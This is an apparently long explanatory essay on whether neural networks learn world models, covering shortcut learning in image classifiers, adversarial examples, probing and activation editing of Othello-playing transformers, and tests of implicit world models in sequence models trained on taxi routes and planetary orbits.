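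Rhee, a physicist, tries to combine the two approaches. He thinks the idea that a word "hooks onto" an object is too simple even for people. We can't inspect another person's private link to Paris, so we judge whether they are referring to it by whether they can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections, explain how the city relates to other things, and pick up the topic again later. Rhee calls the organised set of descriptions, memories, inferences and social uses behind these abilities a *referential profile*. People build profiles partly from perception and memory, but he argues that language models can acquire only derivative ones, as training turns the relations that human practice has left in language into numerical relations among parameters and activations.

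Researchers can test this idea, since a system that cannot distinguish the two cities has a poor profile of either. The idea does less to explain why a profile is about a city at all, and Rhee still relies on the human practice that produced the text to explain that. He describes the evidence from inside networks as indirect.

If the world shapes these relations, networks trained on different kinds of data should arrive at similar ones. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as text and image models improve, they increasingly place the same things close together, because text and images are both projections of one reality. Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard had earlier compared 12 text-only language models with 14 vision models and found that their internal geometries broadly corresponded. *The Vector Grounding Problem* cites this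 result in support of grounding from structure. Such comparisons need careful controls, since similarity scores can rise with network size even when the networks share nothing meaningful. The similarity may also arise because the people who supplied the data tend to photograph and write about the same things.

### Recovering the world from an agent's choices

None of these arguments shows that a capable system *must* model its surroundings. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it need not, because the world is its own best model and a machine can keep sensing it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how capable a system can be without modelling its surroundings.

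The agent lives in an environment with finitely many states. When it takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P_ss′(a). The agent can see which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities, which is enough to simulate the environment.

The agent receives goals made of sub-goals in a fixed order, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal can also offer a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. This guarantee is called a *regret bound*. With δ = 0.2, the agent succeeds at least 80% as often as an ideal agent would.

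A robot's choices can reveal a probability that the experimenter does not know. Suppose a robot faces a sticking door that opens on 70% of pushes. The experimenter, who does not know this rate, offers the robot a choice of two tasks, each requiring ten separate pushes. The "few" task succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and the "many" task succeeds if it opens more than k times. The robot must commit to a task with its first move, left for "few" or right for "many". Skill cannot change how often the door opens, so an ideal robot picks the task that is more likely to succeed.

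| k | Chance of "few" | Chance of "many" | Ideal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Many |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Many |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Few |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Few |

The experimenter sees the robot switch at k = 7 and estimates the probability at 7/10. An ideal robot would switch there only if the true value lay between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more pushes would narrow the range. A less reliable robot makes the estimate less precise. If δ is 0.4, it may still choose "many" at k = 7, because 38% is just over six-tenths of 62%, so it could switch at 7 or 8. The experimenter repeats the procedure for every state, action and outcome, and so recovers the whole environment from the robot's *policy*, the rule that turns its history and its goal into an action.

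For a policy that never chooses at random, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of each estimate P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.7, n = 1,001 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.023. At the same depth, the error is at most 0.065 for an agent that does only a tenth as well as the ideal one (δ = 0.9). When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. For a rare event with P = 0.001, the bound at the same depth and δ = 0.2 is 0.0016, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about such events.

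The result depends on long-term goals. An agent that cares only about the next step needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's policy. They tested their method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. This agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, but the recovered model's average error was still low and fell as the agent mastered deeper goals.

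### Hidden states and random choices

The theorem requires an agent that observes the full state of its environment and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions. For agents that randomise, δ must be below one half, because an agent that chooses between the two tasks by coin toss does at least half as well as the ideal one, yet its choices give no information about the environment. The guarantee is also slightly looser, with the maximum error rising from 0.023 to about 0.032 in the example with 1,001 sub-goals and δ = 0.2.

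Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The robot might have to choose between seeing the door open several times in a row and seeing it stay shut once. An ideal robot would prefer three openings (34%) to one failure (30%), but one failure to four openings (24%). Those two choices alone show that the probability of the door opening is between 0.68 and 0.72.

Even when extended to hidden states, the theorem gives no guarantee about a system that training rewards only for its text. The extension seems relevant to language models, which see text and never the things behind it, and it even covers an environment in which every state looks the same to the agent. But the goals still concern the real states, so somebody outside has to judge whether the agent has reached them, and the agent can succeed without knowing it. In Cifuentes's proof, the agent needs knowledge only to choose its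 first move, and then does well by wandering at random, since there is no penalty for taking a long time. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an ideal agent might need no knowledge of the hidden probabilities. Bender and Koller's octopus, which never sees the islands, is in much the same position if its only aim is to send plausible messages.

### Information without an explicit model

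The theorem applies to a language model only if the model pursues goals and meets the regret bound over many steps, in an environment with fixed probabilities. Predicting well is not enough. Chatbots that write and run programs come closer to meeting these conditions than chatbots that only converse, but the real world is not a finite set of states with fixed rules.

Even where the theorem applies, it concerns what an experimenter can work out from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses a model to plan. Their result also does not meet Li and colleagues' definition, which requires a simple function that computes the world's state from the activations. Instead, the experimenter has to test the policy on many different goals and calculate the probabilities from its choices. The recovered model also may not show which of two simultaneous changes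 caused the other. An agent needs to know this to cope when the environment itself changes.

A robot could pass the door test with a table that lists the right first move for each value of k. The table would contain the information that the door opens on about 70% of pushes, although no entry would represent that number. A table for ten pushes would be tiny, but a table for every goal up to depth n would soon be too large to store, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with n. A robot that stored the probability and calculated its choices from it would need far less memory. This is the compression argument again, and it still depends on whether training finds the shorter solution.

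## The view that learned systems acquire shortcuts rather than models

The third view is that training mostly produces a large stock of narrow rules, which is closer to the robot's table than to a stored probability. People who hold this view can accept that probes find structure inside networks, but they deny that the structure amounts to a model. Their clearest evidence comes from image classifiers of the 2010s.

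### Cows, horses and elephant skin

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial labelling service on photographs of cows. The service correctly labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture. For one beach scene it returned "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no label for the animal, and for another its most specific label for the animal was "mammal".

Beery and colleagues measured how much worse a network recognizes animals at unfamiliar sites. They used camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. The background at each site hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the framing. They trained the network on pictures taken on even-numbered days at ten sites in the American Southwest. It misidentified 19.06% of the animals in odd-day pictures from the same sites, and 41.04% at nine new sites in the same region with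 a similar mix of species. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the error rates to 8.14% at the original sites and 19.56% at the new ones, which is still more than double. The scenery therefore explains only part of the failure, and the network must also have depended on other things that differed between sites, perhaps the lighting or the camera angle.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues traced classifiers' answers back to the pixels. Their method divides the output score among the inputs to the last stage, then among the inputs to the stage before, until every pixel has a share and the shares add up to the score. About a fifth of the horse pictures in a standard collection had a source tag near the edge, and one classifier's score for "horse" came mainly from the tag. When the researchers removed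 the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse".

This classifier was an older type that works from statistical summaries of small image patches. A deep neural network tested on the same pictures relied on the horse and rider, and its output hardly changed without the tag. But the deep network also used a shortcut. Engineers had padded the pictures to make them square, and the network identified aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding. Both classifiers had excellent test scores, which did not reveal either shortcut.

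Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and picked one of 16 categories, and four networks classified the same pictures. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape for people, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

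Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the training photographs, each in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A network with the same design, trained on these images, classified by shape 81% of the time. The design had been capable of learning shape, but ordinary photographs had not required it. Another network, which could combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels, still had the right answer among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10.0% of repainted ones.

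Some of these shortcuts are more damning than others. The source tag predicts the label only because of how somebody assembled the collection. The pasture predicts it because cows usually stand there. Elephant skin is a property of elephants, so a classifier that relies on it has learned something about them, though not their shape.

Shortcuts have also been found outside vision. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a language model that seemed able to judge whether one sentence implied another but relied on surface cues, such as how many words the two shared. Its performance dropped sharply on sentences where word overlap didn't help. The same post describes a network that played the video game Breakout well until researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues had earlier traced a Breakout network's choices to the corners of the screen, where it dug tunnels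 as expert players do, and took this as a sign of strategy. With their method, researchers can see what a network relies on in familiar conditions, but they have to change the conditions to learn how much of the strategy would survive.

### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are inputs deliberately altered, usually very slightly, to make a classifier get them wrong. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces a famous one, a photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after a change too small for people to notice.

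The method behind it comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attack uses the same calculus as training, but it leaves the parameters alone and finds how to adjust each pixel to *increase* the prediction error:

1. Compute the error J(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the parameters, x for the pixel values and y for the right label.
2. Compute the gradient ∇ₓJ, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the error would rise or fall if that pixel became brighter.
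3. Keep only the signs: +1 where brightening raises the error, −1 where it lowers it.
4. Move every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction of its sign.

In symbols, the altered picture is

x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

A very simple classifier shows why such small changes are enough. Suppose it multiplies each of a picture's 10,000 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. It labels the picture "panda" if the total is positive and "gibbon" otherwise. Suppose one picture's total is 0.3. An attacker changes each pixel value by 0.007, darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening the rest. Each change lowers the total by only 0.00007, but together they lower it by 0.7, to −0.4, and the label becomes "gibbon". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and shift the total by about 0.007.

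In general, the total moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. The total therefore moves further when there are more pixels, even though no single pixel changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not simple sums, behave enough like them for the attack to work. On a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, an ε of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the digits.

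"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" concluded that image classifiers had not learned the concepts behind the labels and had built a "Potemkin village" that worked only on ordinary images. Adding adversarial examples (images altered to cause errors) to the training data cut one digit network's error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its remaining errors was still 81.4%.

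### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

The Potemkin village suggests that adversarial changes exploit flaws in the classifier. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that they exploit real patterns in the data, which people can't see. They call any function f from pictures to numbers a feature. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is *useful* if it agrees with the label on average:

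E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is also *robust* if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to each picture:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Ordinary training takes account only of usefulness. To a classifier, ears and a tail have no special status among equally predictive features.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues took each photograph in a training set, say of a dog, and chose another category at random, say "cat". They altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary classifier identified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". The altered set looked to a person like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the right labels.

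| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, right labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would score 10%. The second classifier did far better, so the alterations must have added patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of cats. If they had only exploited quirks of the first classifier, the second could have learned nothing from them about ordinary cats.

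The fixed rule was a safeguard because, with random labels, faint visible traces of a cat might have slipped into the altered pictures. Gabriel Goh found that such leakage could produce a small amount of accuracy. Under the fixed rule, every dog was labelled "cat", so a classifier that learned from visible features would have called ordinary dogs "cat" and scored below chance.

The theory also explains why one alteration often fools several networks, since networks trained separately on similar data pick up the same invisible features. But it does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that exploit no useful feature.

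Defenders of the shortcut view can still answer this experiment. The test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, and if the horse pictures in both sets carried a source tag, a classifier that had learned only the tag would do well on them. Ilyas and colleagues therefore showed that the invisible features are real regularities of the collection, but not whether they are regularities of cats.

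*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested how widely the invisible features are useful. The researchers made pictures in which only those features were informative and trained networks on them by four methods, three of which used no labels (one has the network fill in hidden patches). They measured how well a linear probe could classify pictures from each network's activations. With the least successful method, the invisible features gave 31% of the accuracy that ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures gave, compared with 79% for robust features. On a larger collection the figures were 13% and 67%. They concluded that the invisible features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This result doesn't contradict the accuracies in the table, because a pattern can predict a label without being useful for much else. But a model of a cat should serve more than one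 purpose, so on this point the evidence favours the shortcut view.

### Newer systems and Marcus's case

The networks in the classifier studies are about a decade old, so their error rates cannot be applied to current systems. *WildIng* (2026) proposes a method for recognising animals in pictures from a new region, and tests it on camera-trap pictures from the African savanna and on those of Beery and colleagues. Researchers are still designing such methods, which suggests that unfamiliar places remain a problem, at least for specialised classifiers. This does not show how often the largest systems that handle both pictures and text would miss a cow on a beach.

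Much of the published criticism of such general-purpose systems consists of single cases. In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recounts one from Vered Shwartz, who showed the systems unusual videos. In one, a monkey climbs into a moving bus, snatches a bag and jumps out. People mentioned the theft, while the systems described a monkey that explored the dashboard and hopped out. This fits the shortcut view, since theft by monkeys is rare in training data, but a failure rate can't be estimated from a single video, and newer models have replaced the ones tested.

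Marcus defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of a set of entities in some part of the world. His simplest example is an ant, which keeps a running estimate of its position as it wanders, so it can walk straight home. A reader of a children's story does something similar when keeping track of which character has a wallet.

He argues that language models have nothing of this kind, partly because nobody can identify where a model stores information about a given person or how it updates that information. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a network can hold a usable state without anything that looks like a database entry. Tigges and colleagues, for example, found sentiment spread across many neurons.

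Marcus's examples of failure carry more weight. ChatGPT called the actor Harry Shearer British, although Wikipedia and many other web pages give his birthplace as Los Angeles. Language models that could recite the rules of chess still made illegal moves. Grok 3, a chatbot from xAI, lost to Marcus at tic-tac-toe played with the letters y and z instead of X and O, and kept playing after he had three in a row. A stable record of the board should have prevented it from continuing after the game was over.

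Still, a system can hold a record and fail to use it. Marcus cites work by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, who argue that language models can encode a small set of simple propositions faithfully but do not decode them faithfully. He suspects that the encoding also becomes unreliable as the propositions grow more numerous and complex. If Feng, Russell and Steinhardt are right, some of the failures in Marcus's essay occur because the model does not properly use a record it has, and we cannot tell from a wrong answer alone whether the record was missing or misused.

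The only solid counterexample Marcus had seen was a network trained on the board game Othello, in which researchers reported finding a record of the whole board. He said nobody had systematically extracted such a model from a network trained on a more complicated game, let alone on an open-ended environment, so a result of that kind should change his mind. The model that Richens and colleagues recover from an agent would probably not satisfy him, because it only predicts the next state. He wants to find particular entities and their properties, as in a video game's physics engine.

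### LeCun and prediction in an abstract space

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the fault lies in what engineers train networks to predict. According to Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, he announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to found a company, now called AMI Labs, that would build systems with an understanding of the physical world. He uses "world model" to mean something that predicts the consequences of imagined actions. In LeCun's (2026) design, a system turns what it perceives into an internal representation, predicts how that representation would change under various sequences of actions, and searches for a sequence that achieves the task without breaking safety constraints.

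LeCun (2025) argues that a system cannot learn such a model of the physical world by predicting images or video directly. Suppose a camera films a car approaching a junction beside a tree. The car's position a second later is fairly predictable, but the position of every leaf is not. A network that has to predict the next frame must account for the leaves as well as the car, and there are far too many possible frames to give each one a probability. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns the current and next frames into lists of numbers, which can leave out details such as the leaves, and predicts the second list from the first.

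The lists of numbers that a JEPA predicts could also leave out the car. If the network turned every frame into the same list, its predictions would be perfect but useless, so engineers have to add something to the training to prevent this. Even then, the information in the lists depends on the data and the training goal, as it does in a classifier. If every car in the videos stopped at the junction, a JEPA could learn that junctions make cars stop. Predicting in an abstract space may reduce the computation spent on unnecessary detail, but it does not rule out shortcuts.

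The argument about leaves does not apply to text, because a network can easily give a probability to every possible next word. LeCun objects to language models on the grounds that text is too narrow a source. He and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, however long it was trained. In a lecture in Paris in September 2026, reported in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he again called language models a dead end for reaching human intelligence. A chatbot trained on pictures as well as text could not refute the claim about language alone. A system trained only to predict words or pixels would be a better counterexample to his wider position if it could plan its way through physical situations unlike any in its training data.

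Marcus might not be impressed by that system or by a JEPA that planned perfectly, because he would still look for representations of entities inside them. He and LeCun agree that language models lack world models, but they would test for one differently.

### Shortcuts in people

*Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* replies that people do not have world models in Marcus's sense either. They have "complicated messy thought patterns" that come close to the ideal when they work well. If that is true, occasional absurd mistakes cannot show that a system lacks whatever people have. But the system's thought patterns may still not be equivalent to people's. People in the elephant-skin experiment may also have used shortcuts, but they identified the cat.

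Another reply is that enough narrow rules add up to real competence. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell describes evidence that some networks work from "bags of heuristics", large collections of local rules that sometimes contradict one another but together usually give the right answer. Quanta Magazine compares these rules to the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant, but calls them "hardly worthless" because a language model can hold vast numbers of them. A rule that predicts correctly is a kind of knowledge, but it includes no information about where it stops working.

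Mitchell thinks that people probably use both rules and models. She guesses that limited memory, speed and energy, along with constantly changing surroundings, force them to form abstract models. This is the compression argument applied to brains, and it suggests why training a network with room for billions of rules might not find the shorter solution. Mitchell proposes that machines may need similar constraints. The repainted photographs imposed such a constraint by making the texture rules useless. The network trained on them relied mostly on shape. It also coped better than the ordinary network with every kind of distortion that Geirhos and colleagues tried except blurring, though it had trained on none of them.

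## Whether sequence models track the state behind their data

The Othello network that Marcus accepted as a counterexample is a sequence model, which predicts the next item in a list. Its input is a list of moves without a picture of the board, but the position on the board determines which moves are legal. Board games suit this question because anyone can work out the true position from the moves and the rules, then compare it with the network's activations.

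### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board, starting from four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if the new disc traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, but the list of moves does not record these changes.

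Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network of the same type as GPT-2 on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of up to 60 symbols, each standing for the square played on that move. The network had no information about the colours, the rules or which squares are neighbours, and its training did not reward winning. On games it had not seen, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, they trained another copy without any game that opens on C5, which removes a quarter of the possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

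They then looked for the state of the board in the network's internal activity. Linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty had error rates above 20%, not much better than the roughly 27% they had on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, with one extra layer of computation, were wrong only 1.7% of the time on the trained network, but about 25% of the time on the untrained one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a nonlinear probe may have computed the board itself. The result for the untrained network counts against this, since the probe had the same games to work from. However, an untrained network may pass on the moves in a form that is harder for the probe to use.

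The stronger evidence comes from changing the activations. Suppose that square E6 holds a white disc, and the researchers want to see what the network predicts if its record shows a black one. Let B′ be the board with that one change, x the activations, and L the mismatch between B′ and the board that the probe reads from x. They repeatedly move the activations a small step α in the direction that reduces the mismatch:

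x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

The researchers change the activations at a middle layer and every later layer, because the network would otherwise restore the white disc from activations they had not changed.

Editing the activations changed the network's predicted moves as well as the probe's reading. The method uses the same calculus as an adversarial attack, so it might have changed only the reading and nothing the network relied on. For an edited board with N legal moves, Li and colleagues took the network's N most likely moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missing. Over 1,000 cases, they found 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. Associations between familiar games and replies should be of little use on such boards.

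### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a simpler representation of the same board. Its linear probes classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. The rules are the same for both players, so a network that records discs this way needs only one set of rules. Black discs are "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so converting between the two codings requires combining each disc's label with whose turn it is. A linear probe cannot do this because it only computes a weighted sum.

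Editing the board also became simpler. Adding a multiple of one fixed direction to the activations at each layer changed a disc's owner and reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the direction for "empty" removed a disc and reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

The definition of a learned world model excludes anything that an equally simple function could compute from the raw input. By that definition, the Othello model is a better case than the sentiment neuron. A weighted sum of the move list can show which squares are occupied, because a square never becomes empty again, but it cannot track which discs have been flipped. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured how much of the board can be predicted without computing any flips. The linear probe for black and white scored below that level, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model represents the board. The linear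 probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92% of the gap between that level and a perfect score.

Other networks give similar results. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes networks trained on versions of Othello with different rules. Linear probes could read the board for every version, though less accurately when one network had learned several.

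### How the network works out the board

The network cannot update the board move by move for a whole game, as a person would, because it has only eight layers and a game can have 60 moves. According to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, it appears to rely on many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One such rule might be that if a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, B4 now belongs to that player. A rule like this is often right but not always. The network's record of the board also frequently strengthens and weakens from one layer to the next. The investigation could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) has since used decision trees to search for neurons that follow such rules.

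Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the right moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end. If the network worked out the board first and the moves second, the order should be reversed. As the board fills up, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may not need the whole board. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, with only 0.112 errors on average. The network seems to use the board alongside some quicker method.

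Both sides can therefore cite this network as evidence. It has an accurate record of the board and uses it, but it computes that record with local rules that are not the rules of Othello. A commenter on the heuristics post thinks that such rules may be close to the best possible method for a network of this design. If so, the network relies on them more because it has only eight layers than because it failed to learn. The local rules still matter because they may fail in unusual positions.

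### Maps of places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark ran the names of places, historical figures and works of art through Llama 2 language models and fitted linear probes to the activations. The probes predicted approximate latitudes, longitudes and dates.

The main objection is that counts of how often words appear together may already contain such maps, just as they contain the pairing of countries with their capitals. Texts that mention Lyon probably mention Marseille more often than Osaka, so someone with only these counts could draw a rough map by placing cities that are often mentioned together close to each other.

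This objection assumes that the map exists, and even supports the view that text is a projection of the world. But it weakens the comparison with Othello, because the Othello network needs an up-to-date board to predict the next move, whereas a language model can continue most sentences about Lyon without using the city's latitude. To show that the map is more than a by-product, researchers would have to find a task, such as planning a route, that the network does well because it uses the map.

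### The street-map test

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and others trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The hidden state was the taxi's position, and the true model was the street map. The networks nearly always proposed turns that a taxi could make. But the map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' routes contained streets that do not exist, and the networks performed badly when there were detours.

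At most junctions in a street grid, a taxi can turn several ways, so a network will usually predict a possible turn even if it has lost track of where the taxi is. Vafa and his co-authors therefore compared whole sequences. The network should accept the same continuations after two routes that end at the same junction, but if the routes end at different junctions, it should accept some continuation after one that it rejects after the other.

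Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, point out two limitations of the test. It works only for worlds that a machine with finitely many states can describe, and the researcher has to choose how probable a continuation must be before it counts as accepted.

### Respecting and distinguishing state

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests how networks learn new tasks. Its *inductive bias probe* fine-tunes a trained network (trains it a little further) on a small set of new examples, then measures how it generalizes to other inputs. A network that has learned a world model should tend to give the same answer to inputs that share a state.

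Imagine a counter that moves along three squares, starting on square 1. The moves are R (right), L (left) and S (stay), and the network has already learned to predict legal moves. The tester gives each square a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tunes the network on some labelled lists of moves, and asks for the labels of others:

| Moves | Final square |
|---|---|
| R | 2 |
| R R L | 2 |
| R R | 3 |

The tester repeats the whole procedure many times with new random labels. A network that relies on the counter's position always gives R and R R L the same label, so it *respects* state. It gives R and R R different labels about half the time, as often as the labels of squares 2 and 3 differ, so it also *distinguishes* state. A network that relies only on the last move does neither. It often gives R and R R L different labels although they end on the same square, and it always gives R and R R the same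 label although they end on different squares. The tester needs both measures because a network that gave every list the same label would respect state perfectly.

If m(x) is the fine-tuned network's answer to input x, and φ(x) is the true state, the two measures are

respecting state = P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

distinguishing state = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

averaged over pairs of inputs and many small datasets. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

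Five kinds of network, tested on lines of two to five squares, did well on short lines and worse on longer ones. With five squares, a transformer (the design behind most language models) scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, although the moves it predicted were always legal. On Othello, a transformer's top prediction was legal more than 99% of the time, but it scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. A copy that started untrained and was fine-tuned on the same small datasets scored 0.71 and 0.84.

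Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together states that allow the same next moves. With three squares, this grouping loses no information, because each square allows a different set of moves. With five, the three middle squares all allow the same moves, so distinguishing them in its final activations is less useful to a network that only has to predict the next move. The results fit this explanation. The Othello networks confused different boards more often when the boards allowed the same moves, and when fine-tuned to output the board, a network often gave a wrong board that allowed the same moves as the true one.

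Nanda and colleagues' probes needed around 100,000 examples before they stopped improving, whereas each fine-tuning dataset here had 100. This difference may explain why these scores seem to conflict with the results from probes that read almost every square correctly. A network may contain information that it doesn't rely on when it has few examples to learn from. The networks could still reuse some of what they had learned. In a separate test on new questions about the board, such as which colour had more discs, the transformer trained on Othello reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch.

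### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues also applied their method to orbits. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a star and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² measures how well predictions fit, and 1 is a perfect fit). Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, by describing them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to much else:

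F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

To see whether the network had made the same step, the team fine-tuned it to output forces. The forces it predicted for our solar system were poor, even though the researchers had given it 1% of the true ones. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of other systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. The program returned a different formula for each of five samples of systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) for one of them, and none was Newton's law. The researchers also gave the true states to a simple method that copies the answers for the most similar known cases. The same search, run on that method's predictions, recovered Newton's law every time.

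The result shows that the network did not get the right forces from what it had learned about orbits. I would not conclude that it contained five laws of gravity, because a formula search always returns a formula, which will be arbitrary if the network's answers follow no simple rule.

A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier star, so no network could work out the mass from positions alone. The test also has to allow for this. In the experiment with many systems, Vafa and colleagues did so by supplying two known forces for each system. Because the masses stay the same throughout an orbit, the network only had to learn how the force changes with distance.

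### Which training choices changed the result

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained transformers on simulated orbits and obtained a different result by changing three things.

Liu and colleagues first changed how the network receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol. Each symbol starts with a random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from the data that neighbouring bins are close together. It learned this only partly, since the best linear prediction of a coordinate from these lists had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. The network must recover distances to compute a force that depends on them, so Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

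This created a new problem, because small errors build up when a network feeds its own predictions back in as inputs. The planets it predicted often ended up in the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins.

The last change was to cut the number of past positions the network could see from 100 to two. Newton's law needs no more than that. Over a short interval Δt, the next position is approximately

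r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so a network that sees only two positions has to work out the acceleration to do better than that.

Liu and colleagues then fitted linear probes for the force and for the shape and orientation of the ellipse. The table gives the approximate R² for each.

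| Past positions visible | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

The network fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did, when it had a long memory, and computed forces when it had a short one. Only the third change, shortening the memory, produced this switch. It also made long-range predictions worse, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. An engineer who cared only about accuracy would therefore have kept the longer memory.

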